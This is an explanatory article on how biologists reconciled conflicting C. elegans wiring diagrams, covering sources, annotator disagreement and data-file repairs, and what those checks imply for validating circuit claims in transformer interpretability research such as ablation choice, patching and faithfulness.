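# Reconciling C. elegans wiring diagrams as a model for cross-checking neural network circuits

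## What a worm wiring diagram and a circuit claim assert

A wiring diagram, or connectome, is a map of a nervous system as a graph. Its nodes are cells, and its edges are synapses, the junctions where cells pass signals to each other. Biologists first mapped an animal's whole nervous system this way in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about 1 mm long. They published the map in 1986 and have revised it several times since. Where two records disagreed about which neurons connect, someone had to work out which to believe.

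Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a problem that looks much the same. They draw diagrams, called circuits, of the parts of a trained network that produce some behaviour, and two studies of the same network can arrive at different circuits. Whether the worm biologists' checks can help here depends first on what each kind of diagram asserts.

### The worm's wiring diagram

An adult hermaphrodite worm has 302 neurons, and the same 302 recur from one individual to the next. Each has a name. Many come in left and right pairs, such as AVAL and AVAR, which form the pair AVA. Motor neuron names combine a class and a number, as in DA01. The names let a biologist find the same cell in another animal and check whether it has the same partners.

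Cell membranes and synapses are too small for a light microscope to resolve, so the map is made with serial-section electron microscopy. A technician cuts the worm into thousands of extremely thin slices and photographs them in an electron microscope. An annotator then reads the micrographs, following each neuron from slice to slice and marking its synapses, to produce a reconstruction. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge did this. John White first tried to trace the cells with a computer, but its 64 K of memory was too small for the job. Eileen Southgate instead marked large paper prints by hand, giving each neuron a coloured number and renumbering a track whenever two tracks turned out to be branches of one cell. The project took 15 years from when White started.

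A synapse is either a chemical synapse or a gap junction. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a neurotransmitter that acts on the other, so the edge has a direction, which is visible in the micrograph. A gap junction is a channel that couples two neurons electrically. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* notes that some gap junctions may pass current only one way, but micrographs do not reveal this, and researchers treat gap junctions as undirected edges.

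Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, left out the 20 neurons of the pharynx and three that make no synapses with other neurons. For the remaining 279 they counted 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. A connection is a pair of cells joined by at least one synapse and may contain many, so there are far fewer connections than synapses. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* gives 2,194 directed chemical connections and 514 undirected electrical ones for the same data, or about three synapses per chemical connection. A connection's edge weight is the strength assigned to it, here its number of synapses.

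The usual way to write all this down is an adjacency matrix, a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the number of synapses from neuron i to neuron j. Three neurons that help to control backward movement make a small example. The main target of AIB is RIM, according to *Programmed Cell Death Modifies Neural Circuits and Tunes Intrinsic Behavior*, and RIM forms both chemical synapses and gap junctions with AVA. With invented counts, the chemical matrix might be:

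| From | To AIB | To RIM | To AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIB | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| RIM | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AVA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two gap junctions between RIM and AVA would go into a second matrix as a 2 in the row for RIM and a 2 in the row for AVA.

An entry above zero is a stronger claim than that two cells touch, because a worm neuron connects with only about 15% of the neurons it touches. But some synapses face two cells at once, and the micrograph does not show which one receives the signal. Varshney and colleagues counted both. They also could not tell from the images whether a synapse excites or inhibits.

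The wiring diagram also doesn't show what a connection does for behaviour, so biologists had to find out with other experiments. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston suspected from the reconstruction that certain cells under the skin were touch receptors. When they killed those cells with a laser, the worms stopped responding to a stroke with an eyebrow hair. In *A C. elegans neuron both promotes and suppresses motor behavior*, researchers used light to activate RIM, which made worms reverse. The diagram suggested that this effect ran through AVA and a similar pair, AVE. After the researchers removed both pairs with a laser, the light no longer triggered reversals.

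### Circuits in a trained network

Nearly all circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. Components called attention heads move information between positions, and blocks called MLPs transform the information at each position. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after any layer as the sum of the original encoding of the text and the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs so far.

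Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can treat each component as a node and each route from one component's output to a later component's input as an edge. The result is the model's computational graph. For GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subgraph said to produce a specified behaviour, and a circuit claim is the statement that a given circuit produces a given behaviour in a given model. (Some studies use learned features in place of heads and MLPs as the nodes.)

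The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small receives the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to make later heads attend less to "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

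The evidence for such a circuit comes from ablation, which means replacing a component's activation (its output on a given input) with another value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zero, perhaps because zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on the average activation. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces each activation with an average, and took that average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name stands in a certain place but removes which name it is. Averaging over the original sentences would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name, and the repetition is a clue. A third option, resample ablation, takes the value from a single altered prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists more, including a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss.

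Activation patching turns this into a score. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and records the change in output:

score = M(original run) − M(original run with the component's activation replaced)

Here M is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference. If patching one head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.0, that head scores 2.5. Patching single edges requires a separate run for each one, which is slow with tens of thousands of edges. Attribution patching estimates all the scores together. It multiplies the difference between an edge's original and corrupted activations by the gradient of M, the rate at which M changes as that activation changes. According to Barez and colleagues, two forward passes and one backward pass through the model are enough for the whole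 graph. Because the method uses a straight-line approximation, it can miss effects that are nonlinear or depend on several edges at once.

A discovery method is any procedure that uses such scores, or some other search, to choose which nodes or edges go into the circuit. Faithfulness then measures how closely the chosen circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. One common formula, in Wu and Barez's account, is

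faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

where "corrupted" is the full model's result on the corrupted prompts. With a full-model result of 3.5, a corrupted result of 0.5 and a circuit result of 2.9, faithfulness is 0.8. The ratio can leave the range from 0 to 1. Wu and Barez report a value of 2.15 for one circuit on a multiple-choice question where the model's results on the original and corrupted prompts were close together, so that the denominator was tiny.

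### What an edge means in each

An edge in the worm's diagram means that a physical junction exists between two named cells, regardless of what the worm is doing. An edge in a circuit means that interfering with one route changes one measured output, on one set of prompts, with one kind of replacement value. Changing the output, the prompts or the kind of replacement value may remove the edge from the circuit, even if nobody has made a mistake.

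Flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system, shows the difference between the two meanings unusually clearly. It is an artificial network whose wiring comes from a fly connectome, so we know exactly which of its cell types connect. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) disabled each of its 604 classes of connection in turn, in ten trained versions of the network, and ranked them by their effect on the response to a moving pattern. Dhawan did this with zero ablation, with mean ablation and with values from a different stimulus. On average, only six or seven connections were in the top 20 under all three methods, so which connections ranked highest depended on the method even though the wiring was fully known.

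Whole circuits are also sensitive to the choice of ablation. The circuits in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) rely on resample ablation. Under mean ablation, two circuits for completing code documentation had an accuracy of 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still had an accuracy of 0.92. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier work in which changing the ablation reversed the ranking of circuit discovery methods.

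Ablation can also alter the network under study, whereas tracing a micrograph does not alter the worm. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name only after researchers ablate the regular name movers.

Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every weight, so a circuit is not the counterpart of an incomplete wiring diagram. If anything, the network has too many visible connections, since each component adds its output to a stream that all later components read. But the file contains no fixed link between parts and functions. Barez and colleagues describe single neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that, in the larger GPT-2 Medium, part of the name-completion circuit performs the more general job of copying from a list of options.

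Worm neurons can also have more than one role. RIM promotes reversals under some conditions and suppresses them under others. This does not count against the worm's wiring diagram, because the diagram does not describe roles. A circuit claim is entirely about a role, so it needs to include the conditions under which that role holds. Sheng and Fu (2026) argue in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit, and that researchers should state which graph they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

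### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two lists is usually measured by Jaccard overlap, the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Dhawan also compared two versions of mean ablation that differed only in the stimuli used for the average. Their top-20 lists shared about 16 connections out of about 24 distinct ones, an overlap of about 0.67. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 604 connections would share less than one on average, an overlap of about 0.02.

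The figure depends on the sizes of the lists, so a list of 20 that lies wholly inside a list of 40 scores only 0.5. It also depends on the kind of item compared. Sheng and Fu found low overlap between two models' circuits when they compared groups of connections, and much higher overlap when they compared sets of attention heads.

How strongly an overlap between two sources supports a finding depends on whether they share raw data, a procedure or a specimen, since each of these introduces a different kind of error into both sources.

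| Shared | In the worm | In a network | Error common to both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The same micrographs | The same prompts and the activations they produce | A blurred membrane; a misleading cue in the prompts |
| Procedure | The same rules for tracing cells and marking synapses | The same discovery method, ablation and measure | A rule that always counts too much or too little |
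| Specimen | The same animal | The same trained model | An individual quirk taken for a general fact |

The specimen and the data collected from it can vary separately. Varshney and colleagues, for instance, took new micrographs of slices that White's group had cut from one worm decades earlier. Such combinations are much easier to arrange with neural networks, because a researcher can copy a model exactly and run it as often as needed.

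A second report of a connection adds less evidence if its errors are correlated with those of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a connection is as likely to exist as not, and that each of two sources reports 90% of real connections and 10% of nonexistent ones. One report raises the odds that the connection exists from even to 9 to 1. A second raises them to 81 to 1 if the sources' errors are independent, meaning that, given whether the connection exists, a mistake by one source does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. If both sources make exactly the same mistakes, the odds stay at 9 to 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the odds reach only about 16 to 1, so this partial correlation removes most of the second report's benefit.

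In epidemiology, triangulation means combining several methods to answer one causal question. Lawlor and colleagues' definition, quoted in *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, requires approaches whose main biases are different and largely unrelated. Using different techniques does not guarantee that they meet this requirement. *Triangulation in biomedical research* warns that methods can agree because of a flaw in the data they all use.

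In the worm, for example, Xu, Jarrell and colleagues (2013) found in *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs* that unresolvable ambiguities in the images limit the accuracy of a reconstruction. A second annotator faces the same ambiguities. In neural networks, attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching, though the two involve quite different computations. If both use the same corrupted prompts, their agreement is good evidence that the estimate is accurate but almost no evidence that the prompts isolate the right behaviour.

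Whether two claims conflict depends on the same three things. If two annotators apply the same rules to the same micrographs and only one marks a synapse, one of them is wrong. If the micrographs come from two animals, both may be right, since individual worms differ somewhat in their wiring. Two circuits found in one model under different ablations may also both be right, because each describes the model's behavior under a different ablation.

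## Merging partial records of the worm into one consistent graph

White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, assembled their wiring diagram from several incomplete series of micrographs of more than one worm and called the result a mosaic of several nervous systems. More than two decades later, Varshney and colleagues merged that work with other published and unpublished records. Some of the records disagreed about which neurons connect, and others stopped partway along a neuron.

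### Lists made from marked prints

White's group worked from about 8,000 prints, each showing a slice roughly 50 nanometres thick. They photographed every slice in the nerve ring, a dense ring of fibres in the head that contains most of the worm's synapses. Every third slice was usually enough along simpler bundles.

The group could identify which neuron a labelled fibre belonged to if the fibre reached a cell body. They recorded synapses only after the labelling was complete, following each fibre separately through every slice and listing all its contacts. A synapse between two neurons should therefore have appeared in both neurons' lists, so the group rechecked any contact that appeared in only one.

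The slices came from five overlapping series:

| Series | Part of the worm | Use |
|---|---|---|
| N2T | Head | Sense organs; lost slices limited its use elsewhere |
| N2U, an old hermaphrodite | Nerve ring and more than half the body | Main source for the front of the worm |
| JSH, a larva in the last stage before adulthood | Nerve ring and front of the ventral cord, which runs along the belly | Check on N2U; not part of the composite |
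| N2Y, a male | Region between N2U and JSE | Bridge between the two |
| JSE | Tail and rear of the nerve cords | Main source for the tail |

Where two series overlapped, White's group could recognize the same cells in both animals and join the series there. They used a male for the region between N2U and JSE because they had not reconstructed that region in any hermaphrodite. They had some evidence that this was safe, since the male's motor neurons connected in essentially the same way as those farther forward in hermaphrodites. For another group of cells in the region, they simply saw no reason to expect a difference between the sexes.

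White and colleagues wrote that finding errors was the project's biggest problem. The most common error was switching the labels of two fibres while following a long, featureless bundle. The next most common errors arose in the nerve ring, where many fibres run nearly parallel to the cut and their membranes look blurred. Dirt and missing slices caused fewer errors than either.

The group usually noticed an error because it produced an improbable structure, such as a fibre with two cell bodies or none. They also suspected one when a neuron differed from its partner on the other side of the body, or when the kinds of synapses along a fibre suddenly changed. These checks can expose a switched label, but they pick out what looks unusual, so a mistake that made the left and right sides look alike would have been harder to notice.

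### Bringing the sources together

Varshney and colleagues started with the 1986 monograph by White's group. From its diagrams, figures, tables and text, they typed each neuron, its partner and the kind of synapse into a database. The ventral cord entries were ambiguous because White's group had recorded connections there by class. They might list PVC, for example, without specifying the left neuron, PVCL, or the right one, PVCR.

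To divide such entries, Varshney and colleagues went back to the original notebooks and micrographs. Sometimes the two neurons' synapses in those sources did not add up to the published total for the class. They then kept the published total and divided it in the proportion they found in the older material:

left count = published total × left count in notebooks / (left + right counts in notebooks)

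If the monograph gave 12 synapses for a class and the notebooks gave six on the left and three on the right, the database would contain eight on the left and four on the right. This is a reasonable compromise, but nobody counted either number. The total comes from the monograph and the left-right ratio from the notebooks, so an error in either source carries over into the result.

Varshney and colleagues had a second source for the front of the worm. Richard Durbin had turned White's reconstructions of N2U and JSH into a computer database. *The Organisation of the Adult Nerve Ring* (Durbin, 1987) describes this database, which covers about 175 nerve fibres and gives the number of gap junctions between each pair of neurons and the number of chemical synapses in each direction. Varshney and colleagues used the N2U data, but combining them with the monograph was difficult because it did not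 give each synapse's position along the neuron. For a neuron that continued beyond the nerve ring, they could not tell which of the published synapses Durbin had already counted. They worked out the positions from the micrographs and Durbin's handwritten notes, and took only synapses in the regions Durbin had covered.

The sources also followed different counting rules. Durbin left out any pair of neurons whose only connection was one half of a synapse facing two cells, because he had found these observations unreliable. Varshney and colleagues counted such pairs. Tables made under these two rules would differ even if every micrograph had been read correctly.

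Some details about the animals also needed correcting. Durbin thought JSH was a male larva, but the editors of WormAtlas, an online anatomy reference, note in *NEURONAL WIRING* that it is now believed to have been a hermaphrodite.

Another correction came from light microscopy. Biologists can make a chosen neuron produce a fluorescent protein, which shows its path through the body. These images mostly confirmed the 1986 reconstruction, but they suggested that White's group might have swapped the front parts of the neurons DVB and PVT. Varshney and colleagues therefore swapped the two neurons' connections in front of the vulva, which lies near the middle of the body.

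The largest gaps were in the middle of the worm. Data for 64 neurons had long breaks or were missing, and 61 of these were motor neurons in the ventral cord. Much of the missing data was in White's old notebooks, in an archive at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. The notebooks identified neurons by colour codes that changed with the animal, the part of the body and the magnification of the print. Varshney and colleagues deciphered the codes using code tables and by comparing landmarks in the prints. They found complete reconstructions for 24 of the neurons and partial ones for another 38. They then checked every ventral cord connection against the micrographs, including those already published, and made more than 600 updates. Many of these added junctions between motor neurons and muscles that the earlier annotators had missed.

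White's group had cut slices from the worm N2U but had never photographed a long stretch along its back at high magnification. Varshney and colleagues imaged surviving slices from that stretch with an electron microscope. Because of the slices' condition, they could photograph only one in every two or three, and with limited resources they covered only about 9 micrometres of the gap. This gave them new data for three neurons, DA5, DB4 and DD3.

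In the tail, they compared their connections with a separate reconstruction by Hall and Russell (1991), in *The Posterior Nervous System of the Nematode*. Hall and Russell had traced series of their own, so agreement with them is stronger evidence than agreement between two copies of White's data. But their reconstruction is not completely independent, because they repeatedly re-examined White's series as well as their own to settle difficult points, especially where several fibres run together through a winding bundle. At those points the two reconstructions may agree because both relied on White's images.

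### Matching each record with its partner

Once the data were in one database, Varshney and colleagues applied two criteria for a self-consistent graph. If neuron A has a record of sending a chemical synapse to neuron B, B must have a record of receiving one from A. If neuron C has a record of a gap junction with neuron D, D must have a separate record of a gap junction with C. Wherever a record had no match, they went back to the micrographs and notebooks to find out why.

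They reconciled 561 synapses for 108 of the 279 neurons in this way, a total equal to about 8% of the synapses between neurons in the finished diagram. Of the 561, 49% were chemical synapses listed under the sending neuron, 31% were chemical synapses listed under the receiving neuron, and 20% were gap junctions. White's group had already compared their own pairs of lists, so many of the mismatches probably came from later steps, such as dividing neuron classes into left and right or adding the group's unpublished notebook records.

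A made-up example with four neurons shows how the criteria work:

| Possible connection | First neuron's list | Second neuron's list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, chemical | Sends 4 | Receives 4 | Match |
| B to C, chemical | Sends 2 | No entry | Mismatch |
| C and D, gap junctions | 4 | 1 | Mismatch |
| D to A, chemical | Sends 5 | Receives 5 | Match |

The entry missing from C's list could mean that B's list contains two synapses that do not exist or that C's list omits two that do. An annotator has to check that place in the micrographs. If both synapses are there, we add them to C's list, and if neither is there, we remove them from B's.

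Both lists include the gap junctions between C and D and differ only in the edge weight. Suppose the micrographs show three junctions, but one annotator counted one of them twice and the other missed two. The lists would then give weights of four and one, and both numbers and their average would be wrong.

Suppose the last row is wrong too. Earlier in the series, an annotator switched the labels of C and D. The fibre that sends five synapses to A belongs to C, but it is labelled D in every later print. Whoever follows the fibre will list five synapses from D to A, and whoever follows A will read the same label and list five synapses received from D. The two records match, so comparing them does not reveal the error. This is a serious limitation because, according to White and colleagues, switched labels were their most common kind of error. DVB and PVT may be a real example, and the evidence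 for that switch came from a different kind of microscope.

We can also write this as a small formula. Let T be the true number of synapses from one neuron to another, S the number in the sender's list and R the number in the receiver's list. If the sender's list is off by e and the receiver's by f, then

S − R = (T + e) − (T + f) = e − f

The true number cancels out, so the difference is zero if both lists are right, but also if both are wrong by the same amount, as when both omit a synapse and e and f are both −1. Comparing the lists can therefore reveal only errors that differ between them, and here both lists come from the same labelled prints. A researcher could likewise record each edge of a neural network circuit in two tables and compare them. This would find typing mistakes, but not a fault in the experiment that produced the scores.

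Reciprocal matching was also a fairly small part of the revision. Varshney and colleagues added or updated more than 3,000 contacts, including junctions with muscles, so the 561 reconciled synapses can account for fewer than one in five of the changes. Most of the improvement came from finding lost records and re-examining micrographs.

### Regions that nobody had traced

Varshney and colleagues estimated that their diagram was about 90% complete. Other researchers had used antibodies that stain synapses and found that about 5% of the chemical synapses were missing, mostly along nerve cords where the micrographs were sparse. Many gap junctions were probably missing too, since they are hard to recognize in conventionally prepared tissue. The graph is still consistent despite these omissions, because a synapse that nobody saw is absent from both neurons' lists.

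The diagram also combined partial images of three worms, including the male N2Y, so it can be self-consistent without matching any one animal.

To test how much the remaining errors might matter, Varshney and colleagues randomly altered the diagram 1,000 times, moving each gap junction to a random pair of neurons with a probability of 10% and each chemical synapse with a probability of 5%. Broad properties, such as the typical number of steps between two neurons, stayed reasonably stable. Their predictions about patterns of activity were more sensitive to errors, so they tested those with probabilities of only 1% and 0.5%. Many of the patterns persisted under random changes of this size, but most became mixed up in a worst-case calculation.

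These trials cover scattered mistakes. A switched label instead moves many synapses at once from one neuron to another. It might barely affect an average over the whole network and still make the diagram badly wrong about those two neurons.

Varshney and colleagues also compared their diagram with an earlier compilation. The two differed about as much as if each contact had a 25.6% chance of being moved. They criticized earlier attempts at a whole diagram for assuming, without justification, that several reconstructed neurons represented others.

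Later researchers still had to infer some of the wiring. Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019) re-annotated old micrographs for *Whole-Animal Connectomes of Both Caenorhabditis elegans Sexes*. For regions that no series of micrographs covered, they extrapolated connections from wiring traced elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on the research question. White's group had photographed every slice of the nerve ring, so someone studying signals there has little need for inferred connections. Someone studying how the worm controls its muscles has more reason to check which connections were inferred, because most of the neurons with large gaps in Varshney and colleagues' sources were motor neurons. Matching records would not help to separate traced connections from inferred ones, because a researcher can enter an inferred gap junction in both directions. Researchers also risk circular reasoning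 if they fill a gap by assuming that neighbouring motor neurons are alike and then use the finished diagram to show that they are.

### Repairs to the published files

Reciprocal records still cause problems in the data files that researchers use. OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the worm on a computer, collects published wiring data in a software package called the Connectome Toolbox. OpenWorm's *Validation status of C. elegans Connectome Toolbox Data Readers* lists the problems the package's developers found and how they fixed them.

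Durbin's file had three kinds of problem. One line gave a gap junction between ADAL and ADAR without naming the animal. The file already had an entry for that pair in JSH, so the developers assumed that the line referred to N2U. Some gap junctions appeared in only one direction, and the developers added the missing reverse entries. The gap junctions between RIML and AVAR had different weights in the two directions, and the developers used the larger weight for both.

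Taking the larger number makes sense if annotators miss gap junctions more often than they count them twice, which seems plausible because these junctions are hard to see. But this rule uses only the recorded counts, whereas Varshney and colleagues went back to micrographs and notebooks to settle their mismatches. Both methods produce a symmetric matrix, so a later user can't tell from the matrix alone which one produced a given number.

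The original spreadsheets from Cook and colleagues had one-way records too. OpenWorm lists three such gap-junction connections in the hermaphrodite and six in the male, and uses a corrected version from July 2020 instead. That version also has changes unrelated to symmetry. For example, it omits a gap-junction connection between BDUR and PLMR, which had a weight of 23 in the original. Varshney and colleagues' data don't contain this connection either, but another version of the White data does, with a weight of 1.

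A later dataset for the pharynx, the worm's throat, lists some pairs of cells more than once, and OpenWorm adds the repeated weights. For example, the cells mc1DR and pm4VR have two entries of 3 in each direction, which become 6. That total is right if the entries describe separate junctions, but it should be 3 if someone entered the same junctions twice. Either weight would be the same in both directions, so the reciprocity rule cannot be used to tell which is correct.

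OpenWorm now runs automatic tests whenever its software changes. The tests compare the software's output with selected weights and totals that the developers read from the source files by hand. All the tests for the datasets discussed here passed on 29 September 2026. This is good evidence that the software reads the files correctly, but the tests don't check whether the files describe the worm accurately. For example, the tests for Varshney and colleagues' data check for 6,394 chemical synapses between neurons outside the pharynx, one more than the number in the paper.

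The test values also show how closely related some of these datasets are. The developers check the same four chemical connections in the nerve ring in Durbin's data and in Varshney and colleagues' data:

| Connection | Durbin, JSH | Durbin, N2U | Varshney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAL to AVBR | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| ADFR to AIZR | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| DVC to RIGL | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| RMDDR to RMDVL | 10 | 12 | 12 |

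The last two columns are identical because Varshney and colleagues took their data for this region from N2U. A researcher who did not know this might mistake one set of observations for two studies that agree on every synapse.

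## Independent readings of the same micrographs

Re-reading old micrographs from scratch is a better test of the first reading than copying it. If a second annotator starts from unmarked micrographs, the worm and the images are the same, so any difference between the readings must come from the annotators or the rules they follow. Biologists have re-read several series of C. elegans micrographs since computers made the work faster, and careful readers disagreed about many individual synapses.

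### What an annotator has to judge

Xu and colleagues expect an annotator to trace fibres accurately if the images are clear and closely spaced, except where a fibre about as thin as a slice runs in the plane of the cut. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021) traced the brains of eight worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. They found about four short fragments per worm, on average, that they could not trace to a known cell, and these held only 0.13% of the synapses. This figure does not count switched labels, because a mislabelled fibre is still traced to a cell.

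Synapses are more ambiguous. At a typical chemical synapse, the sending neuron swells and contains a pool of vesicles, tiny sacs of neurotransmitter, beside a dark patch on the inside of its membrane. This patch, called the presynaptic density, can be so faint that one annotator sees a synapse and another does not. Even when annotators agree that a density exists, they may disagree about how many slices it runs through.

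The receiving cell can be just as uncertain. Witvliet and colleagues treated every cell within 100 nanometres of the dark patch as a possible receiver, and also considered signs such as a swelling on the receiving side. More than half of the synapses in their worms faced three cells. A small difference in judgement about one of those cells can add or remove a connection in the diagram.

Annotators need a different rule for neurons that release substances such as serotonin and dopamine. These neurons' vesicles have dark cores, and most of their release sites have no presynaptic density, so annotators look for a swelling full of dark-cored vesicles instead.

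Gap junctions are even harder to spot, because they have no pool of vesicles beside them. Witvliet and colleagues marked only some gap junctions and excluded all of them from the analysis.

### Two readings of 119 synapses

Xu and colleagues measured how much these doubts matter. Their program, Elegance, shows three neighbouring slices side by side. The annotator clicks once on each fibre in each slice, and once on each synapse in every slice where its density appears. A synapse's size is the number of slices in which it is marked. The sizes of all the synapses from one neuron to another add up to the edge weight, which this group therefore counts in slices, or "sections", rather than synapses.

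Two people independently marked the same micrographs of the rear nervous system of a male worm. Between them they found 119 chemical synapses in the part that Xu and colleagues compared:

| Outcome | Share of the 119 | What differs in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, same receiving cells | 41% | Nothing |
| Different size | 25% | An edge weight |
| Different receiving cell | 20% | Possibly which cells connect |
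| Only one annotator marked it | 14% | An edge weight, possibly a whole connection |

The 41% figure understates how reliable the readings were, because it requires agreement on every detail. Both people marked a synapse in 86% of cases, and in 66% of all cases they also chose the same receiving cells. For someone who only wants to know which neurons connect, the last two rows are the important ones, and they cover about a third of the synapses.

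Many of these disagreements have little effect on the finished diagram, because a connection usually contains several synapses. Xu and colleagues tested this with PVX, a neuron that only males have. It has 420 chemical synapses with 55 other neurons, an average of about 7.6 per connection. Three people reconstructed it separately, and their weights for a given connection typically differed by one or two sections, whether the connection was weak or strong.

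Xu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty at around 10% for weights of 10 sections or fewer and 2% for weights of 40 or more. The 10% figure seems too low for the weakest connections. An error of one section is 10% of a weight of 10, but it is half of a weight of two, and it can erase a connection with a weight of one. A diagram from a single reading is therefore much more reliable for strong connections than for weak ones.

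The group then asked whether errors of this size could hide real differences between neurons. The three readings of PVX resembled each other more closely than the left and right neurons of a pair did, even though such pairs should have nearly the same connections. The group concluded that the differences they saw between neurons were real.

That conclusion holds if the three people made their errors independently, but it is weaker if they all made the same mistake, because that would make their readings more alike. For instance, a blurred patch on one side of the worm could lead all three to miss the same synapses, making the left and right neurons look different.

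### Reading the old worms again

Elegance also made it practical to repeat the original reconstructions. One person redid the tail series JSE in 131 hours, a task that had once taken an entire doctoral thesis. N2U, the main series for the front of the worm, took several months instead of years. The same laboratory later published the 2019 wiring diagram by Cook and colleagues, which uses re-annotated images of this kind.

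The new reading corrected some old mistakes, and OpenWorm's *Cook et al. 2019* lists the main ones. In the 1986 reconstruction, the labels of PVCL and PVCR were swapped at slice 1656 of N2U's ventral cord, an error that someone tracing the fibres afresh may not repeat. Cook and colleagues also confirmed that DVB and PVT had been mixed up, and they could not verify the muscle junctions that the 1986 study reported for the neuron RMF.

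Above all, they recorded many more synapses, partly because they looked for more. In the head, they followed the muscles' long arms to the synapses there for the first time. They also systematically marked synapses onto the skin, which White's group had noted only occasionally.

The rest of the increase comes from places that the earlier annotators had already examined. Witvliet and colleagues compared the two readings of N2U over the same brain region and found 1,109 connections only in the new one. For comparison, Durbin's file for N2U has 1,486 chemical connections by OpenWorm's count, although the two numbers do not cover exactly the same cells.

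Flicking through neighbouring slices on a screen may reveal faint densities that are easy to overlook on paper, so some of the 1,109 are probably real synapses that the first annotators missed. But only about 180 of them (16%) were among the connections that N2U shared with both of Witvliet's adult worms. Witvliet and colleagues suggest that the new annotators used different criteria for what counts as a synapse. Looser criteria would add real but unusual synapses as well as false ones.

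Batta, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect*, found that the connections unique to Cook's diagram were much weaker than those it shared with Varshney's. This does not show whether the unique connections are real, because both hard-to-see synapses and smudges mistaken for synapses would produce weak connections.

The re-annotation also had errors. When Witvliet and colleagues traced N2U's head muscles themselves, they found that it had swapped the names of neighbouring muscles in eight pairs, which they could fix. It had also left two muscles, DL7 and DL8, untraced in the brain, and it contained only one of more than 50 synapses onto the muscle VR2. Anyone who looked up DL7's connections there would find none and might wrongly conclude that the muscle was unconnected.

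### Counting the same cells

The increase can look larger than it was if the two totals cover different cells. In *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks*, Onuchin, Chernizova and colleagues (2023) compare 6,334 edges in the new data with 2,990 in the old and write that the number has roughly doubled. They describe both as networks of 302 neurons, but neither total is for a network of that size.

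The larger number is the sum of 4,887 chemical connections and 1,447 gap-junction connections in Cook's diagram of the hermaphrodite. That diagram has 460 nodes, including 132 muscles and 26 other non-neuronal cells. OpenWorm checked the corrected data file and reports nearly the same number of chemical connections, 4,879, including those involving muscles and other cells.

The smaller number, 2,990, is the count of connections among Varshney's 279 neurons. *Vulnerability-Based Critical Neurons, Synapses, and Pathways in the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome* explains that it comes from merging the chemical and gap-junction networks into one directed network. The 514 gap-junction connections become 1,028 because each counts in both directions. Adding the 2,194 chemical connections gives 3,222. In 232 cases, a chemical and a gap-junction connection run from the same neuron to the same partner,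 and merging each such pair into one connection leaves 2,990.

The two totals therefore follow different rules in three ways:

| | 6,334 (new) | 2,990 (old) |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 302 neurons and 158 other cells | 279 neurons |
| One gap-junction connection | Counts once | Counts twice, once in each direction |
| A chemical and a gap-junction connection from one neuron to the same partner | Count separately | Count as one |

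Batta and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by counting only chemical connections between neurons outside the pharynx. They found 3,565 among 280 neurons in Cook's data, 62% more than the 2,194 among 279 neurons in Varshney's.

Gap junctions are harder to compare. *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* gives 2,167 connections for the neurons in the laboratory's online data, including those in the pharynx. This figure must count both directions, because it is higher than the 1,447 for the whole animal. OpenWorm's figure for the older data, which also includes the pharynx and counts both directions, is 1,144. So the number of gap-junction connections did nearly double, but annotators find these connections the hardest to recognize.

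The same study describes the chemical connections between neurons as 20,589 synapses, but this is probably a count of sections, because the laboratory's software adds up sections. A single synapse that runs through five sections would add five to the total. The study therefore probably did not find three times as many synapses as the 6,393 in Varshney's data.

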